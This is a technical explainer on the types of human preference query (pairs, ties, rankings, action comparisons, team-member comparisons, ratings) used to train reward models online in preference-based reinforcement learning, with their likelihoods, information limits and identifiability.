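# Types of preference feedback for training reward models online from human comparisons

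## How a reward model is trained online from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a system to behave well when nobody has a formula for good behaviour. An annotator, usually a person, compares samples of the system's behaviour and picks the better ones. A learning algorithm fits a scoring function to those choices, and the system then trains to get high scores. People who work on language models mostly call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses RLHF as the wider term, which also covers corrections, numerical ratings and other feedback that involves no comparison. Annotators can be asked different types of question, such as which of two clips is better or which member of a team did more, and the type affects what the scoring function can learn.

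### Policies, rewards and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a system observes the state of its environment, takes an action, reaches a new state and repeats. The system's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, nowadays usually a neural network. The states and actions of one episode form a *trajectory*, and a *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory. A *reward* is a number assigned to a single step. The *return* of a trajectory or segment is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting slightly less. Training changes the policy to increase its average return.

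In textbook reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function by hand. That function is hard to specify for a household robot or a car in city traffic, and even one that looks reasonable can produce unintended behaviour under heavy optimisation. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on a standard benchmark's hand-written reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg.

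*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) describes comparisons as requiring annotators only to recognise good behaviour, not to specify it. Demonstrations also avoid the need to specify good behaviour, but few people can demonstrate how a many-jointed robot with a non-human body should move. Annotators can give numerical scores instead, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. The researchers also removed human inconsistency by having a program that knew the true reward supply either comparisons or exact totals. On simulated robots, comparisons still worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely in scale that they were hard to fit. On Atari video games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards, neither kind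 of label was consistently better.

A *reward model* is the function this process produces. It takes a state and an action and returns a number, $\hat{r}(s,a)$, which stands in for the missing hand-written reward.

### The loop

In 2011, two groups independently proposed learning from comparisons of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues made it work with deep neural networks in 2017, and PEBBLE reduced the amount of human feedback required considerably in 2021. Most later work on simulated robots uses some version of the following loop.

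1. The policy acts in the environment, and the program stores the resulting trajectories.
2. The program picks pairs of segments from the store.
3. The annotator watches each pair and says which segment is better, or that they are equally good.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the answers so far.
5. The program goes back through the stored experience and replaces the old rewards with the refitted model's.
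6. The policy trains on these rewards, and the loop starts again.

Christiano and colleagues' method has no step 5. It runs the policy, collects comparisons and fits the reward model in parallel, so the policy never has to wait for a person. Lee and colleagues instead hold feedback sessions at regular intervals, with a fixed number of queries in each.

In the first session, the untrained policy moves at random, so a person has little basis for preferring one clip to another. PEBBLE therefore begins with a phase in which no annotator takes part and the policy is trained on an artificial reward for novelty. For a state $s$, this reward is $\log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$, where $s^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest state in the store. Maximising it leads the policy to visit many different states, so the first clips show a range of coherent movements. Katkuri and colleagues still use such a warm-up in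 2026, in a system where a vision-language model (a language model that also reads images) replaces the annotator. They admit that it is poorly suited to their aim of training physical robots, since a real arm that explores without feedback can do damage.

The choice of pairs matters because 1,000 stored segments make 499,500 pairs, too many for people to label. The simplest method draws pairs at random. Another trains several reward models on resampled copies of the answers and picks the pairs on which the models disagree most. PEBBLE adds a third, which picks pairs where the predicted preference is close to even. In tests by Lee and colleagues, both uncertainty-based methods beat random choice on a four-legged walking task but not on easier tasks. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement worsened performance on some tasks.

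The clips in the 2017 experiments lasted between one and two seconds. Annotators could also declare two clips incomparable, and the program then dropped the pair.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Refitting the reward model requires some assumption about how rewards produce answers. Nearly everyone uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Write $R(\sigma)$ for the return of segment $\sigma$, that is, the sum of $\hat{r}(s,a)$ over its steps. The model gives the probability that the annotator prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$ as

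$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

The right-hand form is a logistic function of the difference in returns. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

If the reward model gives one segment a return of 4 and another a return of 2, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, about 0.88. Returns of 104 and 102 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the returns. The annotator's answers therefore don't determine the overall level of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them.

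Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the *cross-entropy loss*,

$$L = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, y)} \Big[\, y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \Big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the annotator preferred the first segment, 0 if the second, and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, an annotator who picks the first segment adds $-\log 0.88$, about 0.13, to the loss. One who picks the second adds $-\log 0.12$, about 2.13. The push on the difference in returns equals the gap between the label and the prediction, so the expected answer widens the difference slightly (a push of 0.12) and the surprising answer narrows it hard (0.88).

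The formula implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference grows, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. This correction lowers the 0.88 to about 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95, which limits how much a single mistake can distort the reward model.

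### A reward that keeps changing

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy on the reward model, but each refit of the model changes the reward. A policy that was improving before a refit may score badly after it, even though its behaviour and the environment are the same.

How much trouble this causes depends on the algorithm. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from experience that the latest policy has just produced, then discards it along with the old rewards. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms for this reason. These algorithms are stable but need more experience to improve the policy, so they tend to need more labels from the annotator too.

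An *off-policy* algorithm stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. Each entry in the buffer is a transition: a state, an action, the next state and a reward. If the first reward model scored a lurch forward at 0.5 and the second, trained on more answers, scores the same lurch at −0.3, the buffer holds both rewards for the same behaviour. An algorithm that learns from both optimizes a reward that no annotator endorsed.

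PEBBLE's remedy is step 5 of the loop. After every refit, the program runs the new reward model over the whole buffer and overwrites all the stored rewards. This takes extra computation but no annotator time. Lee and colleagues tested it on the four-legged task with 1,400 queries to a simulated annotator. A simulated annotator is a program that answers from a known reward, a hand-written rule or a language model; theirs used the true reward. Relabelling alone improved performance markedly, and the novelty phase added a further gain. The technique is still used. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) describes a system that takes its preferences from a language model and relabels every stored transition whenever the reward model changes.

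Relabelling makes the stored rewards consistent with one another, but not necessarily correct. A reward model fitted mostly to recent clips may score old behaviour poorly. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, guard against this by drawing half of each training batch from the most recent trajectories, where the annotator's answers are most concentrated.

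### What the policy lets the annotator compare

Offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons, so the program can fit the reward model once and freeze it. The annotator's evidence then covers only the behaviour in that set. Online training collects new comparisons as the policy changes, and each version of the policy determines which new clips annotators can compare.

Christiano and colleagues tested whether online feedback matters by gathering all their queries at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and optimizing that part led to odd behavior. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. An annotator still answering questions at that stage would have seen the volleys and could have rated them lower.

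The same mechanism operates in language models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, explain that optimisation shifts the policy's outputs until the reward model is scoring text unlike its training data. The policy can then raise its score without getting better, which is called overoptimisation. In their experiments, which used a large reward model to simulate the annotator, collecting new comparisons on the latest outputs reduced the problem. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

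Comparisons collected during training may still not cover the policy's current behavior. PEBBLE draws its pairs from the whole replay buffer, and Hu and colleagues found that the selected segments often lay outside the region the current policy visits. They restricted the queries to the ten or so most recent trajectories and got better policies from the same number of answers. Drawing even 20% of the queries from the full buffer led to worse performance on their walking and running tasks. For a given number of labels, a reward model that is accurate around the current policy seems more useful than one that is accurate everywhere.

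*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference methods remain limited by what the policy produces. If the policy never produces the best behaviour, annotators cannot choose it, and training may settle on something mediocre. This risk depends heavily on exploration.

In the language-model literature, "online" can mean only that the current policy writes new responses during training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) uses the word this way. Its online and offline methods start from the same fixed set of comparisons, and a model fitted to those comparisons, not a human annotator, judges the new responses. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is an intermediate case. It fits a reward model to stored human comparisons from other tasks, then uses preference labels that the program infers to update the model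 during training on a new task.

### Teams of agents

Everything so far concerns a single learner, but several policies can also act together, as when a group of robots moves one load. Each member is an *agent*, the members' policies together form a *joint policy*, and one trajectory records what they all did. The simplest comparison shows two such trajectories and asks which team did better. For a single learner, *credit assignment* means working out which steps deserve credit for an outcome. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) explains that in a team, each agent must also work out its own share of a joint reward, and can easily mistake its teammates' exploration for chance. An agent that played badly on a winning team gets the same reward as the agent responsible for the win. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*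 (2021) reports little harm from replacing individual rewards with a team reward in the video game Space Invaders. But in a boat-swarm experiment, *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on team-level feedback could not properly separate good boats from poor ones when the judgement depended on how several boats interacted. Feedback on individual boats separated them more clearly.

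### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can determine partly through mathematical proof whether one type of question works better than another. A proof can show that a learner will reach a good policy, or bound the number of comparisons it needs, for every problem that satisfies the proof's assumptions. These often include the assumption that the annotator's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the guarantee does not apply to an annotator whose errors follow some other pattern.

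Experiments with simulated annotators are the cheapest to run and the easiest to interpret. The experimenter knows the true reward, can measure exactly how well the policy does on it, and can repeat the experiment many times; Lee and colleagues averaged over ten runs. Such experiments cannot show how long a person takes to answer a question, or how often a person answers wrongly because the question was hard. A language model used as the annotator makes mistakes, but there is no reason to expect them to be the mistakes people make.

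Only studies with people can settle those questions, and such studies tend to be small. In the 2017 paper, each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, while each simulated-annotator curve is an average of three or five runs, so modest differences between the two could be due to chance.

Training language models shows whether the choice of question still matters in large systems and on open-ended tasks. The true reward is usually unknown in these settings, so researchers evaluate the final policy by collecting more preferences from people or a bigger model. These preferences can share the biases of the feedback being tested.

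The most direct evidence on mixing question types is an experiment that trains one policy on the mixture and another on a single type, the *single-type baseline*. Both policies need the same *labelling budget*, the total feedback allowed, or the mixture may do better only because it had more feedback. Whether two budgets are equal depends on the unit used to measure them. A ranking of five items is one query, but it contains ten pairwise comparisons and may well take a person longer than comparing one pair.

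## The types of preference query

An annotator can compare two segments, rank five of them, choose between two actions, or say which robot in a team did more of the work. To learn from these answers, a program needs a formula for the probability of each possible answer under a given reward. The formula for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave a single recipe for these formulas. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. A *grounding function* $\psi$ maps each option to a trajectory, so that the option has a return even if it is a word or the press of a button. The annotator then picks option $c$ with probability

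$$P(c \mid \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}.$$

When an option corresponds to many possible trajectories, the formula uses their average return. $\beta$ measures how reliable the annotator is. At $\beta = 0$ the annotator is equally likely to pick any option, and at very large $\beta$ the annotator almost always picks the best one. With two trajectories in the set and $\beta = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

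The grounding function matters most when the annotator never compares behaviour explicitly. A person who switches off a robot has chosen "off" over doing nothing. Jeon and colleagues ground "off" to a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is for the rest of the episode, and they ground doing nothing to the trajectory the robot was about to follow. The switch-off then counts as a preference for the first trajectory over the second. This method relies on a guess about what the options were, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong reward. Most of the queries below avoid this risk because the annotator sees all the options.

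Jeon and colleagues derive this formula by assuming only that the annotator's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. Of all the probability distributions with that average shortfall, theirs has the highest entropy, so it adds as few other assumptions about the annotator as possible. Kaufmann and colleagues describe another way to reach the same formula. The annotator perceives the value of each option with a random error and picks the option that seems best, and the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution.

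The size of the set also limits the information in one answer, since an answer chosen from $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Annotator errors reduce the amount further. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to the first segment beating the second by 2 and to it losing by 2. An annotator with $\beta = 1$ picks the better segment with probability 0.88, so the answer carries about 0.47 bits instead of 1.

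### Pairs, ties and strength of preference

In the standard query, the annotator sees two trajectories or segments and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the likelihood of each choice, and each answer provides at most one bit of information. The pair shown determines what the annotator's choice can reveal about the reward. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. If both paths reach the goal but only one crosses the rug, the answer shows whether the rug matters but not how valuable it is to reach the goal.

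When two clips look equally good, a forced choice between them is close to random, so many systems also let the person answer that they are tied. The third option raises the most information one answer can carry from 1 bit to $\log_2 3$, about 1.6 bits. The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to ties, so the loss uses a label of 0.5 for them, and is lowest when the two returns are equal. If the reward model had predicted a 0.88 probability that the first clip is preferred, a tie would give a gradient of $0.88 - 0.5 = 0.38$ with respect to the difference in returns, and training would reduce that difference.

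A uniform distribution over the two segments is a reasonable label if the annotator judged them to be equal, but less so if the annotator couldn't tell. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes a system that treats the two cases alike. It records a language model's answer as a distribution over the two options, and makes the distribution uniform both when the options are equally good and when the language model prefers neither.

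*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) tests this practice. The program asked a language model about each pair of trajectories twice, in opposite orders, and treated the pair as indistinguishable if it did not get a valid, consistent label. Discarding these pairs worked better than keeping them with the label 0.5. Early in training, the language model struggled to distinguish the trajectories, and the 0.5 labels harmed the reward model. Christiano and colleagues' separate "incomparable" answer avoids confusing pairs that are equally good with pairs that the evaluator can't compare.

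Other systems do not use ties. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs et al., 2023) lets people skip a pair they cannot distinguish. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) filters pairs before its simulated annotator answers, removing any whose returns differ by less than 10% of the standard deviation of returns. This removes the pairs people would find hardest, so the simulated comparisons are probably cleaner than human ones would be.

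Annotators can also say how strongly they prefer one segment. On a five-point scale, "much better", "slightly better", "equal", "slightly worse" and "much worse" could become the labels 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and each answer can then carry up to 2.3 bits. A label of 0.75 gives the lowest loss when the predicted probability is also 0.75, which corresponds to a difference in returns of $\ln 3$, about 1.1. The label therefore specifies the size of the difference as well as its direction, but only if annotators mean by "slightly better" what the designer assumed, and two annotators may use the phrase differently. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research in which a graded scale of this kind improved preference learning.

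### Rankings and choices among several

In a ranking query, the annotator sees $K$ trajectories or segments and puts them in order from best to worst. The usual likelihood is the *Plackett-Luce model*, which builds the ranking from a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all $K$ items, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $\sigma^1$ is the item in first place and $\sigma^K$ the item in last place, the probability of the ranking is

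$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \succ \dots \succ \sigma^K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R(\sigma^k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{R(\sigma^j)}}.$$

If three segments have returns of 2, 1 and 0, the annotator puts the best one first with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e + 1)$, about 0.67, and then orders the other two correctly with probability $e/(e+1)$, about 0.73. The probability of the correct ranking is therefore about 0.49. The probability of the exact reverse is only 0.02, and most mistakes will be swaps of two adjacent segments.

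$K$ items can be ranked in $K!$ ways, so one ranking carries at most $\log_2 K!$ bits. For four items, that is $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits. The ranking implies an answer for each of the six pairs, but six separate pairwise answers could carry up to 6 bits. The ranking carries less because it excludes contradictory answers, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A program can still break a ranking into its pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model to them, but treating those pairs as independent overstates the evidence, because one misjudged item affects three of the six pairs.

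An easier version asks only for the best item. The likelihood is the first factor of the Plackett-Luce product, and an answer can carry at most $\log_2 K$ bits, or 2 bits for four items. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a study in which picking the best of the five items the system already ranked highest was much more informative than picking the best of a random set. Both answers have the same limit, so the limit alone is a poor guide to which query to ask.

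Both formulas assume that the odds between two items don't depend on what else is in the set. Near-copies break this assumption. Suppose an annotator finds two clips equally good and chooses each half the time. If the program adds a near-copy of the first clip, the formulas predict that the annotator will choose each of the three a third of the time. A person who sees the copies as the same thing would probably still choose the second clip half the time. A policy late in training produces many similar trajectories, so this problem could easily arise in practice.

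### Groups of trajectories

Hwang and colleagues ask annotators to compare groups of trajectories. Their robot moves through simulated houses, and its reward is a weighted sum of objectives such as speed, exploration and safety. The policy takes the weights as an input, so the program only needs to find the weights that suit a particular user. It generates a group of $M$ trajectories for each of two sets of weights, and the user says which group is better. They argue that this is easier than comparing single trajectories. A robot that puts safety first may bump into a chair once by bad luck, but the difference between careful and hurried behaviour should be clear over several runs.

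The program treats each answer as an inequality that rules out some of the possible weights, then searches for the best weights among those that remain. It doesn't fit a Bradley-Terry probability to the answers. In Jeon and colleagues' formalism, this corresponds to a very large $\beta$, where the chosen option must have at least as high a return as the others. If a program enforces these inequalities strictly, a single mistaken answer can rule out the true weights.

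The formalism also allows a less strict likelihood. If each group represents a random draw from its members, its value is their average return, and the probability of preferring the first group is a logistic function of the difference between the two averages. In both versions, the answer carries at most one bit of information, however many trajectories the annotator watches.

### Single actions and steps

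At the other extreme, the annotator sees one state and two possible actions, or two states, and picks the better one. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these comparisons can be easy to collect, since judging a frame of a video game takes less effort than watching a clip, and that they give a richer training signal. Each answer carries at most one bit about a single decision, while a comparison of two 50-step segments spreads at most one bit over 100 decisions.

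Kaufmann and colleagues consider fine-grained feedback much easier to learn from but often tedious to give. Annotators may also lack the context to judge a single step. One remedy Kaufmann and colleagues describe is to ask about several steps from the same episode together. In language model training, the steps can be sentences or stages of an argument.

The likelihood depends on what the annotator takes "better" to mean. If the annotator is judging only the immediate result, the program can use a logistic function of $\hat{r}(s,a^1) - \hat{r}(s,a^2)$. But a chess player who prefers a queen sacrifice is thinking of the moves that follow. For such cases, Jeon and colleagues replace the reward with the *Q-value*, the expected return from taking an action and acting optimally afterwards. A program that treats Q-values as step rewards and adds them up will count the same eventual success at every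 step that led to it.

*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* describes a method without a reward model, which fits the policy itself to the answers. For whole trajectories, it uses

$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \frac{\pi(\tau^+)^\alpha}{\pi(\tau^+)^\alpha + \pi(\tau^-)^\alpha},$$

where $\pi(\tau)$ is the product of the probabilities the policy gives to the actions in trajectory $\tau$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. This is the Bradley-Terry model with $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ in place of the reward for each step. The same formula therefore works with or without a separate reward model.

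Some queries compare different moments of one trajectory. Annotators can mark where the system moves towards its goal and where it falls back, which helps when episodes start too differently to compare fairly. Jeon and colleagues sketch a related query, which they call "credit assignment" feedback, where the annotator picks the best segment of a given length from a longer trajectory. The likelihood is their general formula with all segments of that length as the options. A 50-step trajectory contains 41 segments of ten steps, so an answer could provide up to 5.4 bits of information. They present the query as a hypothetical example of deriving a likelihood for a new type of feedback, and did not test it.

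### Members of a team

An annotator can judge a team's joint behaviour or its individual agents. To use judgements about individuals, the reward model must give each agent its own score. We write $R^i(\tau)$ for the return of agent $i$ in trajectory $\tau$, and assume for simplicity that the team's return is the sum of its members' returns. We can then ask the annotator three basic questions.

A trajectory-level comparison shows two team trajectories and asks which is better. An *agent-versus-agent comparison* shows one trajectory and asks which of two members contributed more, and its likelihood is

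$$P(i \succ j \text{ in } \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R^i(\tau) - R^j(\tau))}}.$$

An *agent-specific comparison* shows two trajectories and asks in which of them one named agent did better:

$$P(\tau \succ \tau' \text{ for } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R^i(\tau) - R^i(\tau'))}}.$$

Suppose that in trajectory X, agent 1 contributes 3 and agent 2 contributes 1, while in trajectory Y each contributes 1. The team's return is 4 in X and 2 in Y. With a reliability of $\beta = 1$, the three questions get these answers:

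- **"X or Y?"** The difference is 4 − 2 = 2, so the annotator picks X with probability 0.88.
- **"Agent 1 or agent 2 in X?"** The difference is 3 − 1 = 2, so the annotator picks agent 1 with probability 0.88.
- **"In which did agent 2 do better?"** The difference is 1 − 1 = 0, so the annotator picks X or Y with probability 0.5 each.

The trajectory-level answer "X" raises the predicted scores of both agents in X, although agent 2 did no better there than in Y. The question about agent 2 could correct this, but only if the annotator can answer "equally well". If the annotator must choose X or Y, each answer is random, and many repeated answers are needed to show that the true difference is close to zero.

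The answer to each of the three questions carries at most one bit of information, or 1.6 bits with a tie option. Ranking all the members of a team within one trajectory raises this limit, as ranking segments does. *DPM* (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024) combines trajectory comparisons with comparisons of the agents' individual contributions to learn a separate reward function for each agent.

A faster way to get agent-level comparisons is to label each agent and let the program form the pairs. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* uses this method for teams of five boats that defend an area. The evaluator goes through one episode and marks some boats as poor, and the rest count as good. The program then pairs every good boat with every poor one and minimises

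$$L = -\sum_{i \in D,\; j \in L_p} \log P(i \succ j),$$

where $D$ is the set of good boats, $L_p$ is the set of poor ones, and $P(i \succ j)$ is the agent-versus-agent probability. Each boat's score depends on its teammates' trajectories as well as its own, because whether a boat crossed another's path dangerously depends on where both of them were.

Labeling three boats good and two poor gives six comparisons, each between a good boat and a poor one. These comparisons contain at most five bits of information because they come from only five labels. They also aren't independent, since mislabeling one good boat as poor makes three of them wrong or meaningless. The labels don't show how the good boats rank against each other, or how the poor ones do.

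The pairing also discards some information. An evaluator who marks a boat as poor because it left its assigned area is judging that boat alone, but the program turns the mark into a comparison. If all five boats leave the area, which is the worst possible outcome, the evaluator marks them all as poor, the program produces no pairs, and the reward model learns nothing from the episode.

### Ratings

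The main alternative to a comparison is a rating, where the annotator sees one trajectory or segment and gives it a number. Metz and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10 and fit the reward model by minimising the average of $(v - R(\sigma))^2$, where $v$ is the rating and $R(\sigma)$ the predicted return. Squared error is the right loss if ratings equal the true return plus normally distributed random errors with constant variance. A ten-point rating carries at most 3.3 bits of information, and it fixes the overall level of the reward, which comparisons do not determine. The simplest rating is a thumbs up or down, which carries at most one bit.

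A rating often carries less information than its scale allows. Metz and colleagues' simulated annotator divides the range of returns into ten equal intervals and rates each segment by the number of the interval containing its return. If most returns fall into two or three intervals, most ratings are predictable and provide little information for training the reward model.

The scale of human ratings can also shift. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore treat a punishment as the person choosing the trajectory they expected over the one the robot produced. On this view, a rating is a comparison with a trajectory that the program does not observe. During online training the policy improves and expectations probably rise, so a walk that earned an 8 at the start may earn a 5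 later. Squared error treats the two ratings as contradictory, while comparing the walks directly would avoid this problem.

The table gives the types with their likelihoods and limits.

| Query | What the annotator sees | Answer | Likelihood or loss | Most bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Two trajectories or segments | The better one | Logistic in the difference in returns | 1 |
| Pair with ties | The same | First, second or equal | The same, with label 0.5 for a tie | 1.6 |
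| Pair with strength | The same | A point on a five-point scale | The same, with labels between 0 and 1 | 2.3 |
| Best of K | K trajectories or segments | The best one | First factor of Plackett-Luce | 2 for K = 4 |
| Ranking | K trajectories or segments | The full order | Plackett-Luce | 4.6 for K = 4 |
| Group comparison | Two groups of trajectories | The better group | Inequality, or logistic in the difference in average returns | 1 |
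| Action comparison | One state and two actions | The better action | Logistic in the difference in rewards or Q-values | 1 |
| Agent-versus-agent | One team trajectory | Which of two agents contributed more | Logistic in the difference between their returns | 1 |
| Agent-specific | Two team trajectories | Where a named agent did better | Logistic in the difference in that agent's returns | 1 |
| Good or poor labels | One team trajectory | A label for each of n agents | Agent-versus-agent, for every good-poor pair | n |
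| Rating | One trajectory or segment | A number from 1 to 10 | Squared error | 3.3 |

### How taxonomies sort feedback

Comparisons and ratings are only a few of the ways people can teach a machine. Two recent taxonomies cover the whole range, including demonstrations, corrections and facial expressions. Kaufmann and colleagues use six attributes, adapted from an early version of the framework that Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) published in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. The fuller published version has nine dimensions, drawn from a survey of 141 papers, and overlaps heavily with the six attributes.

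| What the dimension describes | Metz and colleagues | Kaufmann and colleagues | Usual value for a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the person evaluates, instructs or describes | Intent | Intent | Evaluates |
| Whether the feedback is deliberate or inferred from other signals | Expression form | Explicitness | Deliberate |
| Whether the person or the program starts the exchange | Engagement | No equivalent | The program |
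| Whether the person only watches or also produces behaviour | No equivalent | Involvement | Only watches |
| Whether the feedback judges one item or several together | Target relation | Arity | Several together |
| Whether it concerns whole behaviours or features of them | Content level | Abstraction | Whole behaviours |
| Whether the behaviour is real or imagined | Target actuality | No equivalent | Real |
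| How long a stretch of behaviour it covers | Temporal granularity | Granularity | A segment |
| How many answers are possible | Choice set size | No equivalent | Two |
| Whether it is the only source of reward | Exclusivity | No equivalent | Either |

Most of these dimensions separate comparisons from other kinds of feedback but hardly distinguish one type of comparison from another. The queries in this section differ mainly in temporal granularity and in the number of possible answers. Ratings are the exception because they judge one item at a time.

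Neither taxonomy has a dimension for which member of a team the feedback concerns. "X or Y?" and "In which did agent 2 do better?" would get the same entry in both, unless a single agent's behaviour counted as a feature of the team's behaviour. Comparisons between agents also fit awkwardly. Kaufmann and colleagues class judgements about different moments of one trajectory as feedback on a single item. By the same rule, a comparison of two agents in one trajectory would be feedback on a single item, even though the annotator is comparing two things.

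### Combining the types in one reward model

All the choice-based likelihoods depend on the same underlying reward, so a program can fit one reward model to several types of query at once. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the answers, assuming the answers are independent given the reward. Each type keeps its own set of options, grounding function and reliability $\beta$.

The value of $\beta$ for each type matters more in a mixture than when there is only one type. With one type, doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling all the rewards, so a wrong value changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. With two types, a wrong value for one can make their answers imply different rewards. Suppose the annotator in the earlier example compares trajectories with $\beta = 1$ but finds agents harder to compare, so that $\beta = 0.5$ for those queries.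 The annotator picks agent 1 in X only 73% of the time. A program that assumes $\beta = 1$ for both types would estimate from the agent comparisons that the agents' contributions differ by 1, when the true difference is 2.

Estimating $\beta$ for each type is difficult. Kaufmann and colleagues describe experiments in which good estimates improved reward learning. But those estimates came from calibration questions with a known reward, and such questions are unavailable for most real tasks.

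The same formula can help decide which type of question to ask next. For each type, the program calculates how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward, and it can weigh that gain against the annotator's time. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best choice at first, when the reward was still very uncertain, and comparisons were better later, for refining the estimate.

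## What each type of comparison can reveal about the reward

Suppose an annotator whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model answers every possible question of one type infinitely many times. The answers determine the exact probability of each choice, but they may not determine the reward, because different reward functions can imply the same probabilities. The reward is *identifiable* from a type of question if only one reward function fits the answers, and *partially identifiable* if a family of functions fits them. Partial identifiability is harmless when every function in the family leads to the same policy.

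### Contributions within a team

In trajectory X of the earlier example, agent 1 contributes 3 and agent 2 contributes 1, while in Y each contributes 1. The program has to recover these four numbers from the answers. The derivation below is our own and uses only the three team likelihoods, with $\beta = 1$ and a team return equal to the sum of the contributions.

Trajectory-level answers depend only on the difference between the team returns, so they give a single equation:

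$$[R^1(X) + R^2(X)] - [R^1(Y) + R^2(Y)] = 2.$$

Assigning contributions of 1 and 3 to agents 1 and 2 in X fits the comparison as well as assigning 3 and 1. The swap makes no difference if both agents train on the team's sum. But if each agent trains on its own fitted reward, agent 1 gets 1 in both trajectories, even though its behaviour accounts for X's whole advantage.

Agent-versus-agent answers give one equation per trajectory, $R^1(X) - R^2(X) = 2$ and $R^1(Y) - R^2(Y) = 0$. Adding 10 to both agents' returns in Y leaves both equations true but raises Y's team return to 22, far above X's 4. A team trained on that reward would learn to produce Y, the worse trajectory. Reward models for language models have a similar ambiguity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves all the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. This is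 harmless for a language model because it doesn't choose its prompts, whereas a team's policies affect which trajectory occurs.

Together, the two types of comparison determine every agent's contribution up to one constant shared by all agents and trajectories. A change to the contributions leaves the agent-versus-agent answers the same only if it adds the same amount $c(\tau)$ to every agent in trajectory $\tau$. With $n$ agents, this raises the team's return by $n\,c(\tau)$, so the trajectory-level answers stay the same only if $c(X) = c(Y)$ for any two trajectories $X$ and $Y$.

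Agent-specific answers give $R^i(X) - R^i(Y)$ for each agent, here 2 and 0. These differences add up to the team's difference, so they also determine the trajectory-level answer. But they determine each agent's reward only up to an additive constant, so they can't show which agent contributed more within a trajectory.

The table gives the true contributions and four alternatives. Each of the last three columns holds everything that one type of question can measure.

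| Contributions of agents 1 and 2 in X | In Y | Trajectory-level: X minus Y | Agent-versus-agent: agent 1 minus agent 2, in X and in Y | Agent-specific: X minus Y, for agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 (true) | 1, 1 | 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 2 | −2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| 3, 1 | 11, 11 | −18 | 2, 0 | −8, −10 |
| 3, 6 | 1, 6 | 2 | −3, −5 | 2, 0 |
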